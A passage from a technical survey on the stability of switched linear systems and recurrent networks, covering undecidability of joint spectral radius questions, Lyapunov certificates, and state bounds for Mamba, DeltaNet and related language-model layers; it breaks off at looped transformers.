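The questions differ because products can grow slowly when the JSR is exactly 1, as the powers of $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ do. For a switched linear model without inputs, the second question is whether the state stays bounded from every initial state under every sequence of modes.

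The proof translates an older undecidable problem into matrices. A *probabilistic finite automaton* reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random between finitely many states. Each letter $a$ has a matrix $P_a$ whose rows list the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, so each row sums to 1. Let $\pi$ hold the starting probabilities, and let $\eta$ have a one for each accepting state and a zero elsewhere. The automaton accepts a word $w = a_1 \cdots a_t$ with probability

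$$f(w) = \pi^{\top} P_{a_1} \cdots P_{a_t}\, \eta .$$

The *emptiness problem* asks whether $f(w) \le \lambda$ for every word, where $\lambda$ is a given threshold between 0 and 1.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis add one more matrix, $P_* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta\,\pi^{\top}$, which restarts the automaton from its accepting states and multiplies by $1/\lambda$. If $P_w$ is the product for the word $w$, then

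$$P_*\, P_w\, P_* = \frac{f(w)}{\lambda}\, P_* .$$

Reading $w$ between two restarts therefore multiplies the result by $f(w)/\lambda$. If some word of length $t$ has $f(w) > \lambda$, repeating it makes the product grow every $t+1$ steps, so the JSR is above 1. If no word does, every such factor is at most 1. The letter matrices before the first restart and after the last one have row sums of 1, so no product has a row sum above $1/\lambda$. All products stay bounded, and the JSR is at most 1. An algorithm for either matrix question would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

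This construction uses one matrix per letter plus $P_*$. To reduce these to two matrices, Blondel and Tsitsiklis place all of them along the diagonal of one large matrix and use a second matrix to move each block of the state to the next position. A switching signal can then rotate the state to apply any of the original matrices to any block.

A two-state automaton with a single letter shows how the threshold matters. Take

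$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

start in the first state and accept in the second. After one to four letters, the acceptance probability is 0.5, 0.65, 0.695 and 0.7085, and it approaches $5/7 \approx 0.714$. With a threshold of 0.7, four letters are enough. The product $P^4P_*$ has spectral radius $0.7085/0.7 \approx 1.012$, so the JSR is at least 1.0024. With a threshold of 0.72, no word is long enough and the JSR is exactly 1. One letter is easy to analyse by hand, but for several letters no computable formula limits how long the shortest successful word can be.

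### Why emptiness is undecidable

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the result to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969 and gives three proofs. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched one of them in 1989, starting from the halting problem for a simple computer with two counters. The automaton's input word is a transcript of the computer's run, and the automaton flips coins to check that each step follows from the one before. A word with a high acceptance probability exists exactly when the computer halts.

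This construction can leave a wide gap in acceptance probabilities, so that either some word has a probability close to 1 or every word has one close to 0. The gap does not carry over to the JSR, because the growth is spread over the whole word. If the threshold is one half and a word of a million letters has probability close to 1, the product roughly doubles every million steps, or grows by about 0.00007 per cent per step.

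Rote also extends the matrix result to pairs in which every entry is positive, showing that it is undecidable whether the JSR of such a pair is larger than 1. The problem is therefore no easier in general for a model in which every coordinate feeds every other than for one in which zeros block some transitions between coordinates.

Integer entries help with one of the two questions, whether the products stay bounded. Products of integer matrices are bounded exactly when there are finitely many different ones, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that an algorithm from 1977 can decide this. *Revisiting Finiteness of Matrix Monoids* (Ait El Manssour, Guttenberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that deciding it takes only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. The integer case is of little use for recurrent models, because if integer matrices have a JSR below 1, all their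 long products are exactly zero, and nothing of the model's earlier state remains after a fixed number of steps.

### What a search can confirm

The undecidability comes only from the case where the JSR is exactly 1. The product bounds described earlier converge to the JSR, so if it is below or above 1, a search through longer and longer products eventually confirms this. The comparisons with 1 are exact when the matrix entries are rational and the program uses exact arithmetic.

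The same bounds approximate the JSR to any accuracy. Blondel and Tsitsiklis call it "not computable" only because no algorithm can compare it with 1 in every case. If an estimate is 1 with an error of at most $10^{-9}$, the true value could be 1 or slightly more, and refining the estimate may never settle which.

If a JSR is above 1, a search can confirm it. No search can confirm every JSR that is at most 1, because running the two searches side by side would then decide whether any given JSR is at most 1, which no algorithm can do.

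### Strictly below one

The proof above does not cover stability, which requires a JSR strictly below 1. The letter matrices have row sums of 1, so each has spectral radius 1. Every set of matrices in the proof therefore has a JSR of at least 1 and is not stable, regardless of the automaton.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether "strictly below 1" is decidable. Jungers and Blondel still described it as unknown in *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices*. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no answer.

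Researchers resolved several related problems in the autumn of 2026. In *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) settled a question that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold had posed in 1976. Korda proved that, for continuous-time systems whose rates of change are polynomials in the state, no algorithm can decide whether every run that starts close enough to zero stays close, even in five dimensions. He found the proof with AI systems, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem.

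A month later, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, treated the stronger property that every run also converges to zero. A search can confirm that any stable system is stable, because each one has a Lyapunov function of a known algebraic form. But no search can confirm every unstable system, so the question is undecidable. Matrix products are similar in that a finite proof exists whenever the JSR is below 1. Nobody knows whether a search can also confirm every case where the JSR is at least 1. If one can, then it is decidable whether the JSR is strictly below 1.

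*Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the closest of these results to switched linear systems, proves that no algorithm can decide whether some product of given $2\times2$ integer matrices is the zero matrix. For a recurrent model with a two-number state and one matrix per token, the question is whether some text can erase the state completely. The proof uses 5,799 matrices. All but one have determinant $p$ or $-p$ for a fixed prime $p$, so their spectral radii are at least $\sqrt p$. The JSR is therefore clearly above 1, and the result has no bearing on stability.

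### When one product attains the joint spectral radius

If the joint spectral radius (JSR) is exactly 1 and some product has spectral radius 1, the search finds that product and correctly reports that the system is not stable. The search runs forever only if the JSR is 1 and every product has spectral radius below 1.

A set of matrices has the *finiteness property* if some finite product attains its JSR. Jungers and Blondel point out that stability is decidable for every set with this property. The product need not be short or obvious. They give the pair

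$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$ adds the second entry of the state to the first and $S$ swaps the two entries. Each has spectral radius 1. The rate of the product $A^jS$ depends on how many additions come between swaps:

| Additions per swap, $j$ | Length | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.272 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.342 |
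| 3 | 4 | 1.348 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.335 |

Three additions per swap is the best possible pattern, and no product shorter than four attains the JSR.

Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured in 1995 that every finite set of real matrices has the finiteness property. Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse disproved this in 2002, and the pair of matrices from Hare and colleagues, described in the first section, was the first explicit counterexample. Decidability, however, depends only on matrices that a computer can represent exactly, such as those with rational entries. In *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, Ahmadi and Jungers (2015) wrote that it was unknown whether all sets of rational matrices have the property.

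Jungers and Blondel reduced this question to pairs of simple matrices. All sets of non-negative rational matrices have the finiteness property if and only if all pairs of matrices of zeros and ones do. If negative entries are allowed, the same equivalence holds with pairs whose entries are $-1$, 0 and 1. The reduction multiplies the matrices by a common denominator to make the entries whole numbers, replaces each coordinate with several copies so that a large entry becomes a group of ones, and then combines all the matrices into two larger ones. Restricting a network's weights to $-1$, 0 and 1 times a common scale therefore does not make the problem easier in general.

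If all pairs of zero-one matrices have the finiteness property, then whether the JSR is strictly below 1 is decidable for non-negative rational matrices, even though whether it is at most 1 is not. The evidence so far covers only small matrices. Jungers and Blondel proved the property for all pairs of $2\times2$ zero-one matrices, and Mejstrik's computer-assisted proof covers the $3\times3$ pairs. Panti and Sclosa, in *The Finiteness Conjecture Holds in (SL2 Z≥0)2*, proved it for all pairs $A$, $B$ of $2\times2$ non-negative integer matrices with determinant 1. For every such pair, one of the five products $A$, $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and $AB^2$ attains the JSR. For the golden-ratio pair with $a = 1$, their rates are 1, 1, 1.618, 1.551 and 1.551, so five small calculations give the exact JSR.

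A stronger version of the conjecture is false even for rational matrices, because we can't always compute from the entries a length at which some product attains the JSR, even if such a length always exists. If we could always compute one, we could check every product of that length and decide whether the JSR is at most 1, which Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved impossible.

### The price of accuracy

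Approximating the JSR is always possible but can take too long. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can estimate the JSR of every set of matrices to any requested accuracy in polynomial time. Tsitsiklis and Blondel proved this in 1997, and Jungers and Blondel add that it holds even for matrices of zeros and ones. Deciding whether the JSR is below 1, or at most 1, is therefore *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

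The polynomial Lyapunov functions described earlier are consistent with this result. For a fixed accuracy, the size of their semidefinite programs grows polynomially with the state dimension $n$, but the exponent rises as the accuracy improves. With two modes, guaranteeing 1 per cent accuracy requires polynomials of degree 70 and computation that grows roughly as $n^{210}$.

### Stable pairs with no small certificate

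The search for a Lyapunov function would be simpler if a known degree were enough for every stable system of a given size. Ahmadi and Jungers showed that no such degree exists, even for two modes and a two-dimensional state. For any number $d$, there is a stable pair of $2 \times 2$ matrices with none of the following:

- a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree $d$ or less;
- a polytopic one with at most $d$ facets;
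- one that is the maximum or the minimum of at most $d$ quadratic functions.

One of their constructions, which comes from Lagarias and Wang, uses the modes

$$A_1 = \alpha^k \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & \sin\theta\\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\pi}{2k},$$

with $\alpha$ slightly above 1. $A_1$ moves the first entry of the state into the second position, enlarges it by $\alpha^k$ and discards the rest. The state then points along the vertical axis, where $A_1$ would erase it. $A_2$ turns it back towards the horizontal axis in small steps and shrinks it by $\alpha$ each time. After $k$ such steps, the state has completed the quarter turn and shrunk by $\alpha^k$, which exactly cancels the enlargement. The product $A_1A_2^k$ therefore has spectral radius 1.

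Turning back early does not help. If we skip $m$ of the $k$ steps, the state avoids shrinking by $\alpha^m$, but only a fraction $\cos(m\theta)$ of it lies along the horizontal axis. For $\alpha < 1/\cos\theta$, the loss always exceeds the gain. The fastest product therefore has length $k+1$, and the JSR is exactly 1.

Ahmadi and Jungers proved that if a Lyapunov function of limited degree or number of pieces attains the exact JSR, a product of limited length attains it too. As $k$ grows, the product that attains the JSR becomes longer, so the function must become more complicated. Multiplying both matrices by a number just below 1 makes the pair stable, but if that number is close enough to 1, proving stability still requires a complicated function. In their experiment with $k = 7$ and a multiplier of $1 - 1/7000$, no polynomial of degree below 24 could prove stability.

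The same theorem limits certificates for sets of matrices that have no fastest product, such as the pair of Hare and colleagues. For these sets, no polynomial, polytope or finite collection of quadratic functions can certify the exact JSR, so any such certificate gives a slightly larger rate.

There is no closed formula for stability either. Ahmadi and Jungers cite a 1990 result by Kozyakin about a pair of $2\times2$ matrices that depends on one parameter. As the parameter approaches zero, the pair switches between stable and unstable infinitely often. No finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities in the matrix entries can describe this pattern.

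A second proof, for pairs of $47 \times 47$ matrices, uses undecidability to show that no single degree $d$ is enough for every stable pair. If one were, a pair's JSR would be at most 1 exactly when every slightly scaled-down copy of the pair had a Lyapunov function of degree $d$. An algorithm by Alfred Tarski decides statements of this kind about real numbers, so it could decide whether the JSR is at most 1. That contradicts the known result that this question is undecidable.

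The proof rules out a sufficient degree that depends only on the size and number of the matrices. They conclude from it that no algorithm can compute a sufficient degree from the matrix entries, but this does not follow, because it would settle the open question above. If "strictly below 1" were decidable, we could compute a sufficient degree by first checking that the system is stable and then trying degrees 2, 4, 6 and so on until one worked.

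### A margin limits the degree

The hard examples all have a JSR very close to 1, and leaving a margin removes the difficulty. With $M$ modes, the polynomial bound of degree $2d$ exceeds the JSR by a factor of at most $M^{1/(2d)}$. If the JSR is at most $r < 1$, every even degree above

$$\frac{\ln M}{-\ln r}$$

is therefore enough to prove stability.

| JSR at most | Sufficient degree, 2 modes | Sufficient degree, 100 modes |
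|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 460 |

These degrees are worst cases. For the experiment with $k = 7$, the formula gives 4,852, far above the 24 that Ahmadi and Jungers found necessary. The larger entries are still far beyond what a solver can handle for a state of realistic size, so a margin makes the search finite but not always feasible.

### Recurrent networks with clipped units

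Tracking which region the state is in can prove stability where the JSR cannot, but this approach has limits too. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that boundedness is undecidable for systems that apply a different matrix on each side of a hyperplane.

Their proof lets the starting state encode a whole switching signal. Two extra numbers, $v$ and $y$, follow

$$v' = \frac{v}{4}, \qquad y' = \begin{cases} y/2 - v/4 & \text{if } y \ge 0,\\ y/2 + v/4 & \text{if } y < 0,\end{cases}$$

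and the sign of $y$ decides which matrix acts on the rest of the state. If $v$ is positive, the ratio $r = y/v$ becomes $2r - 1$ when it is non-negative and $2r + 1$ when it is negative. This doubling reads off the binary digits of the starting ratio one at a time. Since the digits can form any sequence, so can the modes, and the problem is as hard as arbitrary switching.

That system is discontinuous, while most networks are continuous. The closest result to a real network concerns

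$$x' = \mathrm{sat}(Ax),$$

where sat clips every entry to the range from $-1$ to $1$. This is a recurrent network with clipped-linear units, no biases and no inputs. Vincent Blondel, Olivier Bournez, Pascal Koiran and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that its *global asymptotic stability* is undecidable. The property requires every run to converge to zero, and runs that start near zero to stay near it. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, recounts the theorem, along with a version for continuous piecewise-affine systems with a three-dimensional state.

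The state of the clipped network is always bounded, since it enters the box from $-1$ to $1$ after one step. Its behaviour near zero is also easy to determine, because no unit clips there and the update is just $Ax$. The difficulty is in the rest of the box. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.9 \\ 3.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has spectral radius 0.387. Small states quickly decay to zero. But $A$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(1.1, 2)$, which clips back to $(1,1)$, so a run that starts there never moves. In this example, checking one corner is enough to find the problem. In higher dimensions, the state can visit many combinations of clipped and unclipped units in a complicated order, and these sequences can carry out a computation.

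ReLU networks have the same problem because

$$\mathrm{sat}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - 1 .$$

As Löfberg recounts, Korda used a small ReLU network in 2022 to represent clipping and concluded that stability is undecidable for a linear system controlled by a ReLU network. The same representation also turns the clipped network into a purely recurrent ReLU network with twice as many units. Half the units store $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + 1)$, the other half store $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax - 1)$, and the next step recovers the clipped state as $p - q - 1$. The clipped state converges to zero exactly when every entry of $p$ converges to 1 and every entry of $q$ converges to 0. So no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network with biases, whether all its runs converge to a given state.

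These theorems assume exact real numbers. A network on a computer has finitely many possible states, so in principle we could run the network from each one until a state repeats. But with 1,000 state entries of 16 bits each, there are $2^{16{,}000}$ states, which is too many to check.

### Controllers that optimise at every step

Löfberg extended the result to *linear model predictive control*, which is widely used in industry. At each step, the controller predicts how a linear system will respond and applies the input that minimises a quadratic penalty subject to limits. Stability is undecidable even if the controller predicts only one step ahead.

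The simplest construction controls the system $x' = 2Ax + u$. The controller picks the input $u$ that minimises $|u|^2 + |x'|^2$ while keeping every entry of $x'$ between $-1$ and $1$. Since $u = x' - 2Ax$, the penalty equals

$$|x' - 2Ax|^2 + |x'|^2 = 2\,|x' - Ax|^2 + 2\,|Ax|^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on $u$, so the controller moves the state to the point of the box nearest to $Ax$, which is $\mathrm{sat}(Ax)$. The controller therefore reproduces the clipped network exactly, and at every step it has an allowed input and a unique best one.

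In another construction, the state has three entries and the input has six, and only the number of constraints and their coefficients vary. Undecidability therefore doesn't require long planning or a large state. An agent that plans by solving a small optimisation problem at each step can be as hard to analyse over the long run as a recurrent network.

### A fixed number of steps

Reachability is decidable if we limit the number of steps. Suppose we want to know whether a ReLU network with $n$ units can reach an unsafe half-space after $T$ steps from somewhere in a starting box. If we fix which units are active at each step, the whole run is linear, and a linear program can check whether it reaches the half-space. There are at most $2^{nT}$ such choices, so we can check them all in finite time, but with 20 units and 5 steps there can be up to $2^{100}$ of them.

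A general method that avoids this growth is unlikely to exist, because even one step is NP-hard. To see why, take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and let each $x_i$ start anywhere between 0 and 1. The expression

$$x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For the clause above, add $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$. When the $x_i$ are 0 or 1, this term is zero if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The sum of all these terms can reach zero only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. If we call the state unsafe when the sum is at most zero, a one-step safety check decides whether the formula has a solution, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

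The difficulty comes from the many possible starting states or inputs, because a single run with known inputs takes only $T$ updates. Relaxations and careful splitting can make many practical cases quick, but they cannot remove the exponential worst case unless P = NP.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A tool for these problems needs a third answer besides yes and no. As Löfberg puts it, a general method "must permit an inconclusive answer", rely only on sufficient conditions or fail to halt on some inputs. A useful report attaches evidence to each verdict:

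| Verdict | Under arbitrary switching | For the network's own switching |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | a norm or Lyapunov function that contracts under every mode | an invariant set or a piecewise Lyapunov function |
| Refuted | a product with spectral radius of at least 1 | a starting state and inputs that break the guarantee |
| Unknown | the best lower and upper bounds | the methods, time limits and regions left unresolved |

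The two columns can differ. Every run of the two-unit network from the previous section reaches zero within three steps, yet its stability is refuted under arbitrary switching and proved only for the network's own switching. A reader given only the first verdict would reject a stable network.

A result of "unknown" should not count as a pass, however long the search ran. The reduction from automata shows that a system can look bounded on every word up to a million letters and still grow on a longer one.

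For linear modes, developers can avoid the undecidable cases by requiring a margin. With a tolerance of 0.05, Gripenberg's algorithm always halts with a lower bound $\lambda$ and an upper bound $\lambda + 0.05$ on the JSR. If the upper bound is below 1, the system is stable. Otherwise the JSR is at least 0.95 and the developers reject the design, even though it may be stable. They lose little, because a contraction rate of 0.95 already allows an invariant ball 20 times as large as the largest input. The computation can still take too long when there are many modes or the state is large.

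The remaining option is to choose a model whose stability is easier to decide. If all the transition matrices are symmetric, the Euclidean norm of each equals its spectral radius, and the JSR is the largest of these values. The JSR is also the largest spectral radius if all the matrices commute. In either case, one eigenvalue calculation per mode decides stability exactly. Some recurrent language-model layers have a structure that makes even this calculation unnecessary.

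## Language models with recurrent layers: proving the bound or training it in

Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so bounding its state takes a few lines of algebra for each coordinate instead of a search for a norm. Some other recurrent layers allow equally short proofs. When a layer's structure doesn't provide a proof, developers can add a stability condition to the training objective or choose a form of transition matrix that always satisfies the condition.

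### The step size in Mamba

For each token, a Mamba layer computes a positive number called the *step size*. When the step size is $d$, a coordinate with learned decay rate $a$ multiplies its old value by $e^{-ad}$. Take $a = 1$, let $d$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be the number that the token writes:

$$h' = e^{-d}h + d\,u .$$

Every factor $e^{-d}$ is below 1, but small steps bring it as close to 1 as we like, so the joint spectral radius (JSR) over all step sizes is exactly 1. The state need not decay to zero, even if the tokens add nothing to it. For example, if the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, so the state never falls below $e^{-1}$, or about 37 per cent, of its original size.

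The state is nevertheless bounded. Suppose $|u| \le U$. The interval $|h| \le r$ is invariant if $e^{-d}r + dU \le r$ for every allowed $d$, which means

$$r \ge \frac{d}{1-e^{-d}}\,U .$$

The fraction rises from 1 for very small steps to 1.58 at $d = 1$, so the interval $|h| \le 1.58U$ is invariant for text of any length. The proof works because a token that barely shrinks the old value also adds very little to it.

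The general radius formula $b/(1-\gamma)$ does not account for this link because it bounds the decay and the input separately. Even if every step size were at least 0.001, the formula would still give a radius of about $1{,}000U$, because it combines the slowest decay, 0.999, with the largest write, $U$.

For a general decay rate $a$ and largest step size $D$, the bound is $DU/(1-e^{-aD})$. With $D = 1$ and $a = 0.01$ it is about $100U$, so a layer with long memory can still have a larger state. With $a = 1$ and $D = 10$ it is about $10U$. Mamba's step-size formula has no upper limit, so the analyst has to derive $D$ from the range of the layer's inputs.

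The bound also depends on how the model turns continuous decay into separate steps. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) uses $1-e^{-d}$ in Mamba's input term instead of the $d$ in the formula above. The new value is then a weighted average of $h$ and $u$, and the bound is exactly $U$ for any step size. In both versions, $U$ has to come from a bound on the layer below, and a later section explains how to combine layers.

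### Adding rotation in Mamba-3

*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) compares the updates of the three Mamba generations. Mamba-2 divides its state into parts called heads and uses one decay factor for all coordinates in each head. Its input term is proportional to the step size, so the calculation above also bounds the Euclidean length of a whole head.

Mamba-3 groups the coordinates in pairs. Each token shrinks a pair by a factor $\rho$ and rotates it by an angle $\theta$:

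$$\rho\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix} .$$

Rotation does not change the length of a pair, so the length shrinks by a factor of exactly $\rho$ whatever the order of the tokens. In the earlier example, the state grew when the system switched between two spiralling modes that followed ellipses of different shapes. This cannot happen in Mamba-3 because all its spirals are circular. The bound for Mamba-2 also holds for Mamba-3 if Mamba-3's input term shrinks with the step size in the same way.

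Rotation often makes the state smaller in practice without improving the worst case. With $\rho = 0.9$, a pair that receives $(1,0)$ at every step settles at length 10 without rotation but at 0.74 with a quarter turn per step, because successive writes partly cancel. If the writes turn along with the state, they all add up, and the length again approaches 10. When Liang and Song removed the rotation from pretrained models, new writes lined up more closely with the stored state, and the state grew larger.

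### The delta rule

Layers of the DeltaNet family store associations between vectors called keys and values. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, describe the update, in which each token first erases what the layer has stored under its key and then writes a new value there. A gated version also multiplies the old state by a number $a \le 1$. If each value is a single number $v$ and each key $k$ has length one, the state $S$ is a vector and the update is

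$$S' = a\,(I - kk^{\top})\,S + k\,v .$$

Longer values add more columns to the state, and each column follows the same rule.

In two or more dimensions, the matrix $a(I - kk^{\top})$ has norm $a$. If the largest value has size $|v|$, the radius formula gives $|v|/(1-a)$, or $100|v|$ at $a = 0.99$.

The true limit is much smaller. After the erasure, the old state has no component along $k$, while the new value lies entirely along $k$. The two parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

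$$|S'|^2 \le a^2|S|^2 + |v|^2 .$$

The ball of radius $|v|/\sqrt{1-a^2}$ is therefore invariant, and at $a = 0.99$ its radius is $7.1|v|$. No smaller bound holds for all keys, because the inequality is an equality whenever the key is perpendicular to the current state.

Without a gate, $a = 1$, and such keys make $|S|^2$ grow by $|v|^2$ at every token. In two dimensions with $v = 1$, the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ give the state lengths of 1, 1.41 and 1.73 in turn. After $t$ tokens the length is $\sqrt t\,|v|$, or $100|v|$ after 10,000 tokens, although no transition matrix has norm above 1. This growth depends on choosing each key based on the current state. If all keys came from $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, each would hold only the last value written there, and the length would never exceed $\sqrt n\,|v|$.

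In practice, layers also learn a write strength $\beta$, which multiplies both $kk^{\top}$ and $kv$. The bound $|v|/\sqrt{1-a^2}$ holds for $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Some versions let $\beta$ reach 2, which flips the sign of the stored component instead of erasing it and helps the layer count. But at $\beta = 2$ a stored component $s$ becomes $-as + 2v$, so when $v$ has the opposite sign to $s$, the magnitudes of the two terms add.

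| Gate $a$ | Radius formula, $\beta = 1$ | Worst case, $\beta$ up to 1 | Worst case, $\beta$ up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $10\lvert v\rvert$ | $2.3\lvert v\rvert$ | $20\lvert v\rvert$ |
| 0.99 | $100\lvert v\rvert$ | $7.1\lvert v\rvert$ | $200\lvert v\rvert$ |
| 0.999 | $1{,}000\lvert v\rvert$ | $22\lvert v\rvert$ | $2{,}000\lvert v\rvert$ |
| 1 | no bound | grows as $\sqrt t$ | grows as $t$ |

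DeltaProduct applies several erase-and-write steps for each token, so its transition matrix is a product of matrices whose norms are at most 1. Siems and colleagues point out that adding the terms into one matrix would lose this property. For example, two erasures with the same key and $\beta = 2$ would give $I - 4kk^{\top}$, which multiplies the component along $k$ by $-3$. The product form, which they describe as stable, stops the old state from growing, but a norm of at most 1 does not bound what the tokens add, as the last row of the table shows.

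### Lyapunov exponents

The study by Halloran and colleagues was an early stability result for Mamba. They wanted to know whether the small errors of 16-bit arithmetic build up over a long text. Their tool was the *Lyapunov exponent*, the long-run growth rate of small differences along one run:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\|A_T\cdots A_1\| .$$

The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, measures growth along the sequence that actually occurs, whereas the JSR uses the worst possible sequence. For the single Mamba coordinate above, $\lambda$ is minus the average step size. Halloran and colleagues proved that the largest exponent of any Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is at most zero, so small differences do not grow exponentially.

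One experiment measured how much accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed when pretrained models switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Depending on the 16-bit format, the average change was 0.10 or 0.48 percentage points for Mamba, compared with 0.13 or 0.41 for Transformers of similar size.

The theorem does not bound the state itself. The delta rule without a gate also has an exponent of at most zero, but its state can still grow without limit.

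### One condition for every input

Zubić and Scaramuzza prove a bound with a condition that must hold for every input the layer can receive. They work in continuous time, with $\dot h = A(s)h + B(s)x$, where $s$ selects the matrices and $x$ drives the state. In its simplest form, the condition asks for a single positive definite matrix $Q$ and a rate $\delta > 0$ such that

$$QA(s) + A(s)^{\top}Q \preceq -2\delta Q \qquad \text{for every } s .$$

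This is the continuous-time version of the common quadratic condition from the section on Lyapunov functions. If the norm of $B(s)$ is also at most $M$, the system is input-to-state stable under every selection. For $Q = I$ and a run that starts at zero, the proof gives $|h| \le M\max|x|/\delta$. For the Mamba coordinate above, $M = \delta = 1$, which again gives the bound $U$.

In a diagonal layer the condition is easy to check. Zubić and Scaramuzza also wanted a criterion that involves the output and that developers can use during training. They chose *passivity*, which means that the energy stored in the state never rises by more than the input supplies. For one Mamba step with input $x$ and output $y$, they require

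$$\tfrac12 h'^{\top}Ph' - \tfrac12 h^{\top}Ph \;\le\; x^{\top}y - \eta\,|h|^2 ,$$

where $P$ defines the energy and $\eta$ is a small required loss. Substituting the layer's update turns this into a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in which one matrix per token must have no positive eigenvalue. The *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training loss, is the largest eigenvalue of that matrix when it is positive and zero otherwise, averaged over tokens.

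The penalty also discourages very long memory. For one coordinate with $P = 1$, the inequality can hold only if the squared decay factor is at most $1 - 2\eta$. With the value they used, $\eta = 0.001$, the decay factor itself cannot exceed 0.999.

They tested the regulariser in a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with a short-range attention branch, using seven datasets and four forecast lengths. The average violation fell from 0.0358 to 0.0029, which is the 92 per cent drop mentioned earlier, and violations fell in all 28 combinations of dataset and forecast length. Forecast error on clean data changed by at most 0.018 per cent. Letting the model learn a diagonal $P$ lowered the violation slightly further.

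This does not prove passivity, which requires every eigenvalue to be zero or below. The largest eigenvalue found in the tests fell only from 2.60 to 1.90. The average over tokens can be good even when a few tokens violate the condition badly, and an attacker would look for those tokens.

Across five kinds of data corruption, the regulariser reduced the average violation from 0.0235 to 0.0051 and the peak size of the state by about 4 per cent. But forecast error was about 127 per cent higher than on clean data, with or without the regulariser. Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest that much of the error comes from the rest of the network, which the regulariser does not constrain. They also note that the model never saw corrupted data in training. They limit their claims to the Mamba core of this one architecture, and the experiments did not include language models.

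### Transition matrices that cannot violate the bound

A suitable formula for the transition matrix rules out the violations that a penalty can leave. In *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) write each transition matrix as $A = PD$. The diagonal matrix $D$ shrinks every entry of the state, and $P$ moves each entry to a position that depends on the input. $P$ can move several entries to the same position, where it adds them together.

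The Euclidean norm is the wrong measure here. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

has this form, and its Euclidean norm is 1.27. But if we measure a state by the sum of its absolute entries, moving entries cannot increase the sum and $D$ reduces it. If every factor in $D$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$, this norm is a common Lyapunov function with contraction rate $1-\varepsilon$. For $N$ entries, and a starting state and inputs of Euclidean length at most $b$, Terzić and colleagues prove that the state's length never exceeds $\sqrt N\,b/\varepsilon$. With 128 entries and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about $1{,}130b$.

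In their model, a sigmoid function keeps the factors below 1 but lets them come arbitrarily close to it. Their bound, unlike the one for Mamba, does not assume that the input shrinks when a factor approaches 1. It therefore gives a fixed region only if the factors have an explicit upper limit below 1.

*MIRA* (Luo, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists the range of single-step eigenvalues for several layers, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet (0 to 1, excluding 1) and DeltaNet without a gate (0 to 1, including 1). These ranges keep the old state from growing in all three layers, because the transition matrices are symmetric and the Euclidean norm of a symmetric matrix equals its largest absolute eigenvalue. For matrices in general, eigenvalues below 1 do not prove stability under switching, as the first section showed.

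Their own design, also called MIRA, passes each token through several stages. Each stage rotates an incoming signal together with a stored one and multiplies both by a factor $r \le 1$. Luo and colleagues show that its stability condition holds "almost surely", meaning that the exceptions have probability zero. A stronger argument covers every input. A rotation does not change the sum of squares, so adding up the stages gives

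$$|\text{new state}|^2 \le r_{\max}^2\big(|\text{old state}|^2 + |\text{input}|^2\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest factor. This has almost the same form as the inequality for the delta rule. If the developers keep $r_{\max}$ below a fixed number less than 1, it proves a bound for every sequence of tokens.

### Looped transformers

In the looped transformers mentioned earlier, the long run is a large number of passes over the same text and not a longer input. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) write one pass as

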